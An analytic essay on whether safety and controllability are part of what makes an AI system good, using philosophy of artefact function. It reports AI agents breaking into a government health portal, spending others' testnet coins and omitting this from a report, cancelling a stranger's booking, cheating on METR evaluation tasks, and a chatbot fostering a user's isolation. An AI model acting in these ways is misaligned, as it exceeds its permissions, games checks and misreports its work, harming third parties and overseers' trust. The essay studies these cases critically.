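# Whether safety and controllability are part of what makes an AI system good

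## What is being asked when an AI system is called good

People call AI systems good or bad of their kind, as they do cars, cameras and surgeons, but what "good" covers is less settled for AI than for cars. On one view, it includes safety (freedom from unacceptable risk of harm) and controllability (the degree to which authorised people can halt, correct, redirect or restrict a system while it runs), so a system that injures people or that nobody can stop is a bad one. On another view, these are separate matters, and a system can be both excellent at its work and dangerous. Benchmark scores, purchasing decisions, product standards and court judgments all include some judgment of how good a system is. The question has become more pressing with AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can browse, run code and log in to services, and so act on the world as well as produce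 text.

### The research agent

Suppose a health economist asks an agent how much a government spent last year on one class of medical service. The public pages do not give the figure. The agent finds a flaw in the statistics agency's server, sends the server instructions through the public reporting form, reads files it has no permission to read, and returns the right number. It deletes nothing and touches no patient's records. Did the agent perform well?

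A similar case occurred in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health institute, the agent turned to the government's Medicare statistics portal and took public and non-public data from it. OpenAI told the agency that the model had read portions of internal program files, listed others and written a small test file, and that a review had found no sign of access to patient-level records. The research agent in the example differs from the real one only in that its final answer is stipulated to be correct, so nobody can avoid the question by replying that the task failed.

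OpenAI and the Australian government agreed on much about the real case. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its models "took actions we did not intend", and the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, calls the situation "obviously unacceptable". Neither was discussing whether the agent was good at research. Two people can disagree about that after reading the same log, and more detail from the log would not settle it. The economist has the figure she wanted and may say that the agent did well. The administrator who has to secure the server may say that a competent researcher does not get figures by breaking in.

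The same disagreement affects how METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, scores its tests. METR (2026) ran an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a suite of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in the hours a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent set-up. In one task it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If METR counts such attempts as failures, which is its standard rule, the estimate is about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raises it to more than 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regards none of these figures as a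 robust measurement. All three estimates come from the same runs and differ only in how they treat attempts that involved cheating.

Part of that gap has an ordinary cause. A model that copies the answer to a long task has not shown that it could do the task, so the highest figure is a poor measure of skill even if one has no objection to cheating. The research agent is a harder case because breaking in took real skill and the number is correct.

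### Three kinds of value statement

*The dual nature of technological concepts* (Hansson, 2002) divides value statements by how the speaker specifies the criteria. Some leave the criteria unspecified, as in "Her decision was very good." Others name a viewpoint, as when someone calls a bridge design aesthetically better than the alternatives but economically poor. The rest name a category, as in "This is a good pen", and compare the thing with the standards for that category. The same woman can be a good engineer and a bad mother because the two categories have different standards.

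"A good AI system" is like "a good pen" in that the noun supplies the standards, and there are usually several. Hansson observes that a viewpoint picks out one dimension, whereas a category brings a list of criteria, which is probably incomplete. Few people would think to include "does not leak toxic substances" among their criteria for a good camera, but they would soon add it if they came across a camera that leaked. So the fact that nobody wrote "does not break into government servers" into the description of a research agent does little to show that it isn't a criterion for a good one.

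However, the list does not include everything a buyer cares about. Hansson argues that, in ordinary usage, an overpriced hammer that drives nails superbly is still a good hammer. Its price affects whether to buy it, but not whether it is a good hammer. He also separates the criteria for belonging to a category from the criteria for being a good member of it. A CD player that tends to explode is still a CD player, but a bad one. Most of the dispute about AI is over whether the break-in is like the explosion, which would make the research agent a bad agent, or like the price, which would make it a good agent that somebody has excellent reasons not to use.

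Whether an AI system counts as good also depends on which category the speaker has in mind. For a penetration tester, a program that companies use to attack their own defences, getting into the server would count as success. Hansson proposes that something good in a functional subcategory is also good in the broader category, as a good compass saw is a good saw, but that something bad in a subcategory may still be good in the broader one, as a bad flutist may be a fine harpist and so a good musician. On this view, a bad research agent might still be a good AI system because it programs well. Any model that is good at one job would also be a good AI system, which is hard to accept for such a broad category. A verdict on "the research agent" is therefore easier to defend than one on "the AI", though it still depends on what the agent is for, and theories differ on whether designers, users,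 history or shared norms determine that.

### Performance and quality

Much of the confusion comes from treating "performance" and "quality" as synonyms. Performance is how well a system achieves the results its task is scored on. Quality is how well it meets all the standards that apply to things of its kind, and performance is one of those standards. So "the agent performed well" judges the agent from one viewpoint, though no adverb marks it as such, while "it is a good agent" judges it as a member of its category.

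People confuse the two in both directions. A reader may take a high benchmark score to mean that the model is good, and a critic may take the break-in to mean that the agent was not really capable, though the break-in is itself evidence of capability. Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, sees the first error in his own field. His *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024) criticises a literature preoccupied with overall performance at the expense of context. One of its examples is judging clinical AI against clinicians' past performance, which may be the wrong standard for situations that nobody has met before.

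Judging an AI system's performance separately from its safety still involves value judgments. Whoever writes the scoring rule decides which results count, and METR's standard rule already counts a success achieved by forbidden means as a failure. The research agent performed badly under that kind of rule, but perfectly under one that checks only the number. Someone who says "it performed well, but it was unsafe" has assumed the second kind of rule, often without noticing.

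### Safety, reliability, control and alignment

Four further terms tend to travel together, and each can come apart from the others.

Habli defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and society, including the people exposed to the risk, should decide how much is acceptable. Safety differs from staying within one's permissions. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes an OpenAI research model that had to deploy contracts on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain whose coins have no monetary value. The model could not get coins from the usual free dispensers, so it wrote a script that derived accounts from publicly known recovery phrases, found one with enough funds, spent them, and left their origin out of its final report. The model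 did almost no harm, but it had no permission to spend the coins. One harmless outcome is also weak evidence that the model is safe, because safety depends on the risk of harm. OpenAI commented that a model can substitute its own judgement about likely harm for the account holder's permission. The same habit could cost account holders money on a network where the coins have value.

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its specification requires over a stated time and under stated conditions. A program that reads traffic signs might have a specification that covers only clear weather. It could meet that specification almost without fail and still miss a "slow down" sign in fog, which would make it reliable but unsafe on a foggy road. It is also common for a program to be safe but unreliable, such as one that crashes harmlessly every other day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus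 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda with more than a hundred contributors, has separate headings for defining a system's purpose and for checking that the system works as specified, and reliability concerns only the second.

Things can go wrong even when an AI system remains controllable. In TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), an Australian user, fourth on a waitlist, asked his agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent tested whether the booking software would let it cancel other people's places, and in doing so removed the stranger who was first in line. The user moved up to third. He told the agent to undo the cancellation, and it replied that it could not. Nothing in the story suggests that he had lost the power to halt or redirect the agent, but he could not get the stranger's place back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin,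 Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and distinguishes losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to bring about what one wants in the world. Controllability here means control of the AI system.

Alignment is the fit between what a system tends to aim at and what a particular party wants from it, so a claim that a system is aligned should specify the party. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a system perfectly aligned with its developer will remain controllable, but an unaligned one may be controllable too, given sufficient safety measures. For example, an agent that would break into any server it could reach is controlled but not aligned if it runs on a machine with no network connection. Whether such measures can contain a highly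 capable system is disputed. The same paper adds that alignment with the developer may leave users with less control, as when an assistant follows its developer's policy over a user's instructions.

### One run or the whole model

"The agent behaved badly" may refer to a single run or to the model behind it. Similarly, a pen may leak because that particular pen is cracked or because the design is faulty. A single run is the closest equivalent to a single pen, because every copy of a model is the same file and its behavior varies with the instructions, the available tools and chance in how the model produces its output.

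Information Age reports that OpenAI found the Medicare run in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". One run among billions is almost no evidence of how often the model does this. The large total does not show that the model rarely trespasses either, because many of those runs may have given it no opportunity to, and the rate that matters is the rate among runs that did. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that OpenAI has since said its agents affected dozens of third parties by bypassing security controls or causing other problems. That is better evidence about the models than any single break-in, but it still does not provide a rate.

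It also matters which system is being judged. The agent in the Medicare case was internal and lacked the safeguards usual in public models, so a verdict on it does not carry over directly to the product that customers buy. METR notes that the prompts in its test set-up and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. A cheating rate therefore describes a model under particular test conditions.

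### Two senses of capability

"Capability" can mean what a system can do, or what people can get done with it. Finding and exploiting a flaw in a server is a capability in the first sense, whether or not anybody wanted the system to do it. Researchers who use the word this way distinguish it from propensity, a system's tendency to use its abilities in a particular way. METR, for example, focused on capabilities rather than alignment in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models.

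In the second sense, the break-in makes the research agent less capable. The economist wanted a figure she could publish, but she may be unable to cite this one without explaining how she got it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives this some support at the scale of an economy, finding that concerns about reliability and security are leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents. People who say that safety work is capability work usually have this second sense in mind, while those who say the two are independent usually mean the first, so they may not actually disagree.

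Whether the second sense makes safety part of capability in every case depends on which people one counts. The gym agent moved its user one place up the list, but the loss fell on a stranger who was not trying to get anything done with it.

### The four positions

On the constitutive view, safety and controllability are part of what "good AI system" means, so an unsafe system is a bad one. The research agent is therefore a bad agent even though it returned a correct answer, much as Hansson's exploding CD player is a bad player even if it sounds good.

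Defenders of the separate-dimension view hold that safety and performance are different qualities, and that a system can be high on one and low on the other. They would call the research agent good at research and dangerous, and would want those two facts reported separately.

On the threshold view, a system must meet a minimum standard of safety to count as good, but exceeding that standard does not make it better. Some release decisions are similar. OpenAI dropped the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation.

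On the context view, safety belongs to a system as used in a particular setting, not to the model itself. Habli similarly describes safety as a property of the whole system, affected by the software, hardware, people and institutions around the algorithm. The judgment about the research agent would then apply to the arrangement that gave it open internet access and a question that public pages could not answer.

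## Decide what the system is for

Breaking into a server is a fault in a research agent but a success in a penetration-testing agent, so we have to decide what the program is for before we can judge the break-in. The same is true of simple tools. Maarten Franssen's *Technical Functions*, an encyclopedia entry on how people judge artefacts, gives the example of using a Phillips screwdriver to open a paint can. That is a mistake, though not a moral one, and it doesn't show that anything is wrong with the screwdriver. Franssen adds that saying an artefact malfunctions implies at least one reason not to use it as designed. Such a judgment makes little sense to someone who doesn't know what the artefact was designed for.

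Everyone agrees about screwdrivers. People disagree about what a chatbot is for, and philosophers disagree about what would settle the matter.

### One chatbot, four answers

Suppose a company releases a chatbot as a writing assistant, but many people use it for company. Before each release, the company compares several trial versions and keeps the one people talk to longest. A clinic also uses the chatbot on its website to sort appointment requests. One night a lonely man complains to the chatbot about his sister, and it agrees that he should stop answering her calls. He stops, and she was the only relative who checked on him. Has the chatbot failed at what it is for?

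Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas would begin with the use plan, a series of actions, including handling the artefact, by which someone means to reach a goal. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, sets out their conditions for ascribing a function relative to such a plan. The person ascribing it must believe that the artefact has a certain capacity and that this capacity would help the plan succeed. She must be able to justify both beliefs, though hearsay from a competent source may be enough. The plan's developers must also have deliberately selected the artefact for that capacity and told others about the plan.

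The company's plan was for drafting text, so on this account the evening conversations look like improper use. Houkes (2006), in *Knowledge of artefact functions*, traces the notion of "improper" use to designers telling users how they ought to use things. But De Ridder points out that users can devise their own plans, which may become standard. If some users publish instructions for setting up the chatbot as a companion, then it is a companion relative to their plan, and it has just done that job badly.

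The demand for justification limits what a company can claim. De Ridder imagines a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. His intention doesn't make the result a spacecraft, because nobody has good reason to think matchsticks could fly. By the same reasoning, a company can't make its chatbot a therapist by calling it one. De Ridder also loosens the first condition, requiring only a belief that the artefact "has or should have" the capacity. Otherwise a phone would stop being for conversation once its owner learned that the microphone was missing, and a company could answer every proven defect by saying that its product was never for the thing it failed to do.

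Another difficulty is that "the designer" is often many people. Pearce (2016) makes this point about modern artefacts generally in *Collective intentionality and the social status of artifactual kinds*. One firm may train the model behind the chatbot, another may write its standing instructions, and the clinic may add more. They may not all have the same plan in mind.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, Ruth Millikan holds that an artefact's direct proper function is the effect for which people selected and reproduced its ancestors. The company kept the versions of the chatbot that people talked to longest, so the chatbot's function is plausibly to keep people talking, whatever the company says. It did this rather well when it sided with the lonely man against his sister. A version that finished his letter in two minutes and let him go to bed would have performed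 that function less well.

New inventions have no ancestors to inherit a function from, so Millikan adds derived proper functions, which come from the maker's intention. A new kind of can opener is for opening cans even if it doesn't work. The chatbot's first release had writing as its derived function. Later releases also have a function inherited from earlier ones, which conflicts with the derived one, whereas in most artefacts the two are the same.

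This account can also favour safety. If a developer discards versions that give harmful advice, avoiding harm is part of what the surviving version was selected for, and a harmful answer is a failure by that standard. Whether the account favours safety therefore depends on what the developer actually selected for, which outsiders seldom know.

Robert Cummins defined function, originally for biology, as the contribution that a component makes to some capacity of a larger system. Beth Preston extends this to artefacts, such as a dinner plate used as a saucer for a potted plant. On this account the chatbot has several functions at once: it sorts requests in the clinic's booking system, provides companionship to a man at home and helps the company keep subscribers. The account is useful for tracing what the chatbot does in each place, but it gives little guidance on what the chatbot ought to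 do. *Social Norms in Artefact Use* (Scheele, 2006) gives the example of a car with a cleaner engine. The car contributes less to global heating than it used to, and so has lost a function of this kind, yet nobody would say that it malfunctions. Calling the chatbot's advice a failure therefore requires a standard from outside this account.

Amie Thomasson holds that to make a new member of an established kind, a maker must largely share earlier makers' concept of that kind. Such concepts include norms about how people should treat the thing, as well as its function. Sponges and paper towels both wipe up spills, but people rinse sponges and throw away paper towels. The norms for chatbots are still forming. Some people treat them as reference tools whose answers need checking, while others confide in them.

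In Scheele's view, a common use of a thing becomes its proper function when rights and obligations attach to that use. People often stand on chairs, but someone who falls off a swivel chair has only himself to blame, whereas if his car fails to start he can blame the manufacturer. Scheele also thinks that if everyone adopts a new use, it will soon displace the one the designer intended. He allows that identical artefacts may have different proper functions in different groups. The chatbot would then be a companion among people who hold the company responsible for how it treats the lonely, and a misused writing tool among people who don't. This test is somewhat circular, since people often decide whom to blame by asking what a thing is for. Long practice has settled both questions for cars, but people have been using chatbots for much less time.

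None of these accounts is clearly right on its own. *Theories of Technical Functions* argues that those based on intention, causal role and evolution each have drawbacks, and that these drawbacks appear complementary for technology. The maker's use plan is the sensible starting point for judging an AI system, because people have relied on what the maker told them to expect. But a verdict should also consider whether the company's release decisions or most users' habits point to a different function. Otherwise, any company could escape criticism by describing its product narrowly. Courts deal with the same problem by considering a product's foreseeable uses as well as its intended purpose.

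### Whether "AI system" sets any standard

So far the chatbot has been a writing assistant or a companion, and each of those words implies a standard for judging it, but "AI system" may not. In *Thomson on goodness*, Lenman (2018) summarises Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that nothing is simply good, only good in some way or at something, such as football or baking. In *Normativity* (2008), Thomson argued that some kinds of thing set a standard for what counts as a good one and others do not. Anyone who knows what a toaster is knows roughly what a good one does, but knowing what a pebble is doesn't tell anyone what a good pebble would be. Someone who wants to skim a pebble across a pond will still prefer some to others.

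"AI system" seems more like "pebble", a term that carries no standard of quality, because it covers spam filters, chess programs, driverless cars and chatbots, which have no job in common. Hansson would probably disagree, since he proposes, as an empirical hypothesis, that every category of technological object carries some standard of quality, and he could not find a clear exception. Electrons and hedgehogs have no such standard, though he thinks we would soon develop one for hedgehogs if we started eating them. Planks and steel wire do have one, even though people use them for many purposes.

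A general-purpose model, which its developer offers for many different tasks, is comparable to steel wire. A wire manufacturer doesn't know whether a given coil will end up in a fence or a piano, but nearly every buyer wants wire that is even and bends predictably. Similarly, nearly everyone who uses a general-purpose model wants it to follow instructions and to stop when told. So there does seem to be a standard for general-purpose models as a kind, though one with few requirements, and there is a good case for including part of controllability in it. Whether safety belongs there is harder to say, because the harms that matter vary so much with the use. A wrong drug dose could kill someone in a clinic but would hardly ever come up in a code editor.

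Some categories also have a standard that no decent person wants to see met. Hansson's example is the landmine. People in civilised circles don't speak of "a good landmine", though they can say that one contains a good screw. A program built to defraud pensioners is similar. Engineers might call its speech synthesis excellent, but few people would call the program a good AI system, however much money it stole.

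### From one job to the whole model

Under Hansson's rule, "good" carries over from a functional subcategory to the wider category, but "bad" does not. A multi-purpose saw that is a bad hacksaw may still be a good saw, because it is a good compass saw. The rule appears to let a company avoid the problem of general-purpose systems by pointing to something that its model does well. However, it covers only subcategories that specify the function more precisely. A good cheap saw need not be a good saw, because "cheap" specifies only the price.

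A general-purpose model might write excellent code but be dangerous as a companion, perhaps because it encourages isolated people to depend on it. By the rule, its coding makes it a good AI system, and its failings as a companion don't make it a bad one. The company would therefore be entitled to advertise it as a good AI system, however much it harmed the people who used it as a companion.

One reply is that this conclusion is true but uninformative. If the term "AI system" implies hardly any standard, then being a good AI system is not much of an achievement, and calling a system one does not amount to recommending it for every use.

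The rule helps the company even less if it claims to have a good *general-purpose model*. Under Hansson's definition, anything that meets the criteria for a subcategory must also meet those for the wider category. A coding assistant need not be general-purpose, so "coding assistant" is not a subcategory of "general-purpose model", and the rule doesn't apply. Similarly, being a good sprinter doesn't make someone a good decathlete. If the company sells the model for everything, the model's conduct as a companion counts towards how good it is at what it is sold for.

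We also have reason to doubt the rule itself where people can get hurt. Hansson's examples of bad members are a flutist who plays poorly and a saw that cuts metal badly. Those failures are harmless, and anyone can avoid them by hiring another flutist or using another saw. Suppose the multi-purpose saw threw its blade across the room whenever someone used it on metal. Many people would hesitate to call it a good saw, however well it cut curves in wood. How much they hesitated might depend on how easily the dangerous use could happen. A model that runs only inside a code editor and declines other conversation is like a saw with the metal-cutting setting locked, so praising it for its code seems fair. If the coding assistant and the companion share one chat window, a user who came for help with a program may stay to talk and be exposed to the model's failings as a companion.

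### A taxi and a universal agent

Two well-known definitions in AI research differ in the same way. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, uses an automated taxi to show how to specify a task. The taxi's performance measure, the standard by which a designer judges its behaviour, includes safety and legality as well as speed, comfort and profit. A taxi that reached the airport quickly by driving along the pavement would score badly. "Performance" in this sense is close to what quality means here, but people who read that a system must maximise its performance measure can easily miss how much that measure may include.

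Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit any machine, so they named no job. Informally, they take intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formal version the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Its universal intelligence is

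$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where the symbols mean the following:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, with the Greek capital upsilon, is that agent's score.
- $\mu$ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
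- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment, which halves with each extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.
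- $\sum$ means that one multiplies the expected reward by the weight for every environment in $E$ and adds up the results.

Harm can affect this score only through the rewards. An environment might give a reward of 1 for the correct figure on medical spending and 0 for anything else. An agent that breaks into a server to get the figure and an agent that finds it in a library would then both get 1. Another environment might be the same except that it gives 0 to an agent that enters the server without permission. $E$ contains both of these environments, along with one that rewards only break-ins and need not take a much longer program to describe. An agent that always refuses to break in loses reward wherever break-ins are rewarded. The formula favours agents that quickly learn what the environment rewards and are good at getting it, whatever it is.

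This doesn't show that safety is no part of a good AI system, because the measure doesn't rate systems as examples of their kind. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov. It scores very low because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue could do nothing else. A crude learning program would score higher by keeping a table of which actions had led to reward, choosing the best-looking one 90% of the time and acting at random otherwise, but nobody looking for a chess computer would have preferred it. The measure is also hard to use in practice because no program can compute $K$ exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

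The taxi list doesn't prove the opposite either. Russell and Norvig could include safety because they had already said that the machine was a taxi, which can obviously injure pedestrians. A list for a chess program wouldn't need to include it. People who disagree about whether safety is part of AI performance may be thinking of different examples, with some picturing a machine that does a job around people and others an agent with no particular job.

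### What to name before giving a verdict

An evaluator can avoid most of these confusions by writing down four things before calling a system good or bad.

1. The kind. This should be the narrowest description that fits what people use the system for, such as "coding assistant". The maker's instructions are the first evidence, and the evaluator should check them against what the maker selected for between versions and what users hold the maker responsible for. If these point to different kinds, each kind needs its own verdict.
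2. The users. A programmer who reads every line before running it can manage with an assistant that would be hazardous for a beginner.
3. The setting, including the tools and permissions that the system has there and who is watching it.
4. The people affected, including those who never chose to use the system, like the stranger who lost a place on the gym's waitlist.

The chatbot may be a good writing assistant for adults who check their letters before sending them. It is a bad companion for isolated people at home, whose relatives also suffer. Nobody can say yet whether it is good at sorting a clinic's appointment requests, because nobody in the story has tested whether it spots the urgent ones. Patients who have never heard of the chatbot depend on it to do that.

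The research agent is a harder case. It is fairly clear what kind of system it is. Its user is an economist who has to be able to cite her figures, it has open access to the internet, and the people it affects include the staff of a statistics agency. People can agree on all of this and will still argue about whether the agent is good, because it did produce the figure, and nobody had asked for the break-in it carried out along the way.

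## Decide whether harmful side effects make it a bad system

The economist got the figure she asked for. The agent broke into the agency's server to get it, which left the agency's staff to secure the server, but to her the break-in was an unwanted effect of a search that otherwise worked. Philosophers of technology have argued over similar cases with drills, pens and ovens. They often argue about whether a harmful effect means that the thing has malfunctioned, which is a narrower question than whether it is a bad example of its kind.

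### A user's reasons

On the account that Franssen, in *The normativity of artefacts* (2006), gives, to call a drill good is to say something about what a person has reason to do with it. Let *K* stand for a kind of artefact, *K*-ing for using such a thing for its proper purpose, and *x* for the thing in question. His two formulas come to this:

- "*x* is a good *K*" says that *x* has certain features, and that they give anyone who wants the result of *K*-ing a reason to use *x* for it.
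- "*x* is a malfunctioning *K*" says that *x* has certain features, and that they give a person a reason not to use *x* for *K*-ing.

Someone who wants a hole in a wall has a reason to use a drill with a strong motor and a chuck (the clamp that holds the bit) that grips firmly. The formula for "good" mentions what the person wants because someone who doesn't want a hole has no such reason. If the chuck slips, someone who wants a hole has a reason not to drill with it, though they may still use the drill for something else. Franssen's example is a burnt-out iron, which makes an excellent paperweight. He also adds conditions about the user and the circumstances, since a good drill is useless without electricity and a good car gives a twelve-year-old no reason to drive to school.

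Suppose the drill makes perfect holes but its casing gets hot enough to burn the hand. The motor and chuck give a reason to use it and the casing gives a reason not to, so by these formulas it is both a good drill and a malfunctioning one. Both can be true, since people often have reasons for and against doing the same thing. But a customer who wants to know whether the drill is any good still has no answer.

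The formula has the same problem with drills that nobody would complain about. Every drill is noisy, and the noise is a reason not to use it, so the formula implies that every drill malfunctions. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) builds on the work of Jesse Hughes, who read the formula as covering a car that pollutes too much, because the pollution is a reason not to drive it. Few mechanics would say such a car has malfunctioned if it runs as its makers expected.

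Franssen could reply that only some reasons count. He explains the value of an artefact by the outcome of using it, and for a knife he lists the smoothness of the cut, the shape of the pieces, the effort involved and anything else that people consider relevant to the outcome. But we can't use this formula to decide whether a burnt hand is relevant to the outcome of drilling. We have to decide that first, and in the case of AI, people disagree about whether harmful side effects are relevant.

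### Weighing the reasons

Franssen distinguishes whether a person has a reason to do something from whether she ought to do it, which depends on the balance of all the reasons. An obvious repair is to use that balance in both formulas. A drill would be good if a person who wants a hole ought, on balance, to use it, and bad if she ought not to. The hot drill could then no longer be both good and bad for the same person doing the same job. Most commuters have stronger reasons to drive than to avoid adding to pollution, so their cars would no longer count as malfunctioning.

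However, the repair excludes some things that clearly malfunction. Franssen himself gives the example of a bank robber whose gun has jammed. The gun is broken, but the robber may still do well to wave it about, so the jam isn't a conclusive reason against using it. Floridi and colleagues make a similar point about a car that squeals horribly. Something is wrong with the car, but its owner has to get to work and may be right to drive it.

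The repaired formula for "good" has two problems. If a good drill lies next to an excellent one, the balance of reasons favours the excellent one, so the formula implies that the good drill is no longer good. The formula also makes a drill's goodness depend on how urgent the job is. Someone who has to free a child from a locked room and has only the hot drill should use it despite the burn, but that doesn't make it a good drill.

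Weighing the reasons only settles what one person should do on one occasion, but a judgment that a drill is good should hold across occasions. We can get closer to such a judgment by considering an ordinary user, an ordinary job and the other drills she could buy. The hot drill is then a bad one, because most people could use another drill and not burn themselves. But this still leaves open whether to weigh burns to other people's hands, and for the research agent that question matters most.

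### Building side effects into the standard

Stan Godlovitch took another approach in 1990, in an article about musicians and their tools. His definition, which Hansson quotes, says that one tool is functionally superior to another if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. Yield. It produces the intended results at least as fully.
2. Facility. It makes those results easier or cheaper to get, or is more efficient.
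3. Risk. Its unintended results are no worse.

Only the facility condition requires a tool to improve on its rival. A more powerful drill that burns its users is therefore not superior to a weak, cool one, however great the gain in power, and the weak one isn't superior to it either. By the same reasoning, a coding assistant that writes better programs but deletes more files would be neither better nor worse than its rival. Oddly, if two drills differ only in that one stays cool, the cool one isn't superior, because it is no easier or cheaper to use, unless we stretch "easier" to include not having to wear gloves. The definition is close to the threshold view, since harm can stop a tool from counting as better but removing the harm is rarely enough to make it better. The difference is that the minimum is the rival tool's level of safety.

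Hansson thinks the definition is on the right track, but he drops cost and treats ease of use as part of the yield. He also replaces comparison with two criteria for a functional category. The positive criterion is what the objects are supposed to do when someone operates them adequately, and the negative criterion is the absence of unintended effects. He avoids the word "risk" because effects that are certain to occur should count too. In his view, a motor that turns at the required speed but vibrates too much is malfunctioning.

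Under this definition, unlike Godlovitch's, removing a harm makes a thing better. Hansson says that we would consider a hammer that never hit its user's thumb better than the ordinary kind. We don't call ordinary hammers defective for hitting thumbs, presumably because no one sells a hammer that avoids them. The standard depends on what is available, and it will rise as designs improve.

Besides his exploding CD player, Hansson gives the example of a leaking pen, which he considers a bad specimen of its kind however beautifully it writes. He adds in a note that Franssen seems to disagree, since Franssen claims in a 2002 manuscript that a leaking pen is bad but not malfunctioning. Franssen's 2006 formula would apparently make it malfunctioning too, because inky fingers are a reason not to write with it. Either way, both agree that the pen is bad, and someone grading an AI system can usually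 rely on that agreement and ignore the word "malfunctioning".

The word "unintended" is harder to leave aside. The company that sold the writing assistant kept the versions that people talked to longest. If the company meant the lonely man to stay up half the night talking, that effect was intended, and Hansson's negative criterion, read literally, doesn't count it against the system. It would be better to count effects that the user or other affected people don't want. But then we have to decide whose wishes count, and we can't determine that from the maker's intentions.

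### Dysfunction and misfunction

Floridi and colleagues have separate words for failing at a job and for doing it harmfully. An artefact dysfunctions if it is less reliable or effective than one can justifiably expect of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth usually starts the car but sometimes doesn't, and a cracked windscreen wiper leaves streaks. An artefact misfunctions if it does what it is supposed to do but also has unintended and undesirable effects. Two of their examples come from product recalls. A film camera took good pictures but overheated and could burn the person holding it, and a gas range cooked well but scorched the floor because it lacked an adequate heat shield.

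Floridi and colleagues reject the objection that a camera's function is to take pictures without burning anyone, which would mean that the overheating camera dysfunctions. They reply that such a description would never end, because it would also have to say that the camera makes no smoke, gives off no foul smell, doesn't interfere with other appliances, and so on. They prefer to call harmlessness a constraint on how the camera performs its function. Their argument is a good reason to leave harmlessness out of the camera's function, but not out of its quality, because Hansson already allows that our list of criteria for a good camera is unfinished. We can say that the overheating camera performs its function but is a bad camera, as most people would.

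They then ask why a scorched floor is a misfunction when a car's exhaust is not. Both effects are unwanted, and the car's designers knew about the exhaust. They answer that the scorching is avoidable, since other ovens cook without damaging the floor, whereas a petrol engine has to produce exhaust. An effect counts as avoidable only if people can get comparably useful alternatives without extraordinary effort. They suggest that as clean cars become available at similar prices, we may come to regard exhaust as a misfunction too.

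The test for a whole type of artefact has three conditions. Using things of that type must typically produce the side effect, the side effect must be a reason not to use them, and it must be possible in principle for comparable types to do the same job without the side effect.

The words "in principle" make a large difference to AI systems. Suppose every company's research agent sometimes breaks into servers. If we can compare an agent only with products already on sale, none of them misfunctions, because they all have the same fault. If we can compare it with an imaginary agent, almost any harm is a misfunction, and petrol cars have always misfunctioned. Floridi and colleagues use both standards. They require an available alternative when they discuss cars, but when they imagine a world with only one word processor, they compare it with a possible program that meets the same specification.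 A workable compromise is to ask whether a competent developer could have built, at a reasonable cost, an agent that finds obscure figures about as well and stays out of other people's servers. An agent that stays out by refusing half its assignments would not be comparable.

### Whether software can malfunction

Drills wear out, but programs don't. As *When Good Software Goes Bad* (2014) puts the traditional idea, software is in theory a technology that cannot break, and any bug that comes to light later was a flaw in the original design or implementation. Floridi and colleagues turn this idea into an argument that software cannot dysfunction:

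1. To dysfunction is to do worse than one can expect of things of the same type.
2. All copies of a program contain the same instructions, so on sound hardware they all do equally well.
3. No copy can therefore dysfunction. If one copy crashes where the others don't, the hardware is at fault.
4. The program as a type cannot dysfunction either. If every copy fails to do what people wanted, somebody made a mistake in designing or writing it, and each copy follows that mistaken design perfectly.

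They imagine a program that was meant to multiply two numbers but adds them because of a coding error. In their view, strictly speaking, we should judge each copy as an adding program, and by that standard it never fails. In a real case, the developers of the online game EVE Online issued an update containing a file with the same name as one the operating system needed to start. Several thousand computers would not start afterwards, but no copy of the update was worse than any other.

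They do allow that a type of software can misfunction, but only by comparison with other software. In their imaginary example, a word processor restarts whenever a user types in a left-to-right language, switches to a right-to-left one and indents the text, while a rival program handles the same steps without restarting. They doubt that even this is strictly a "misfunction", because the fault can always be traced to a mistake in the design or specification.

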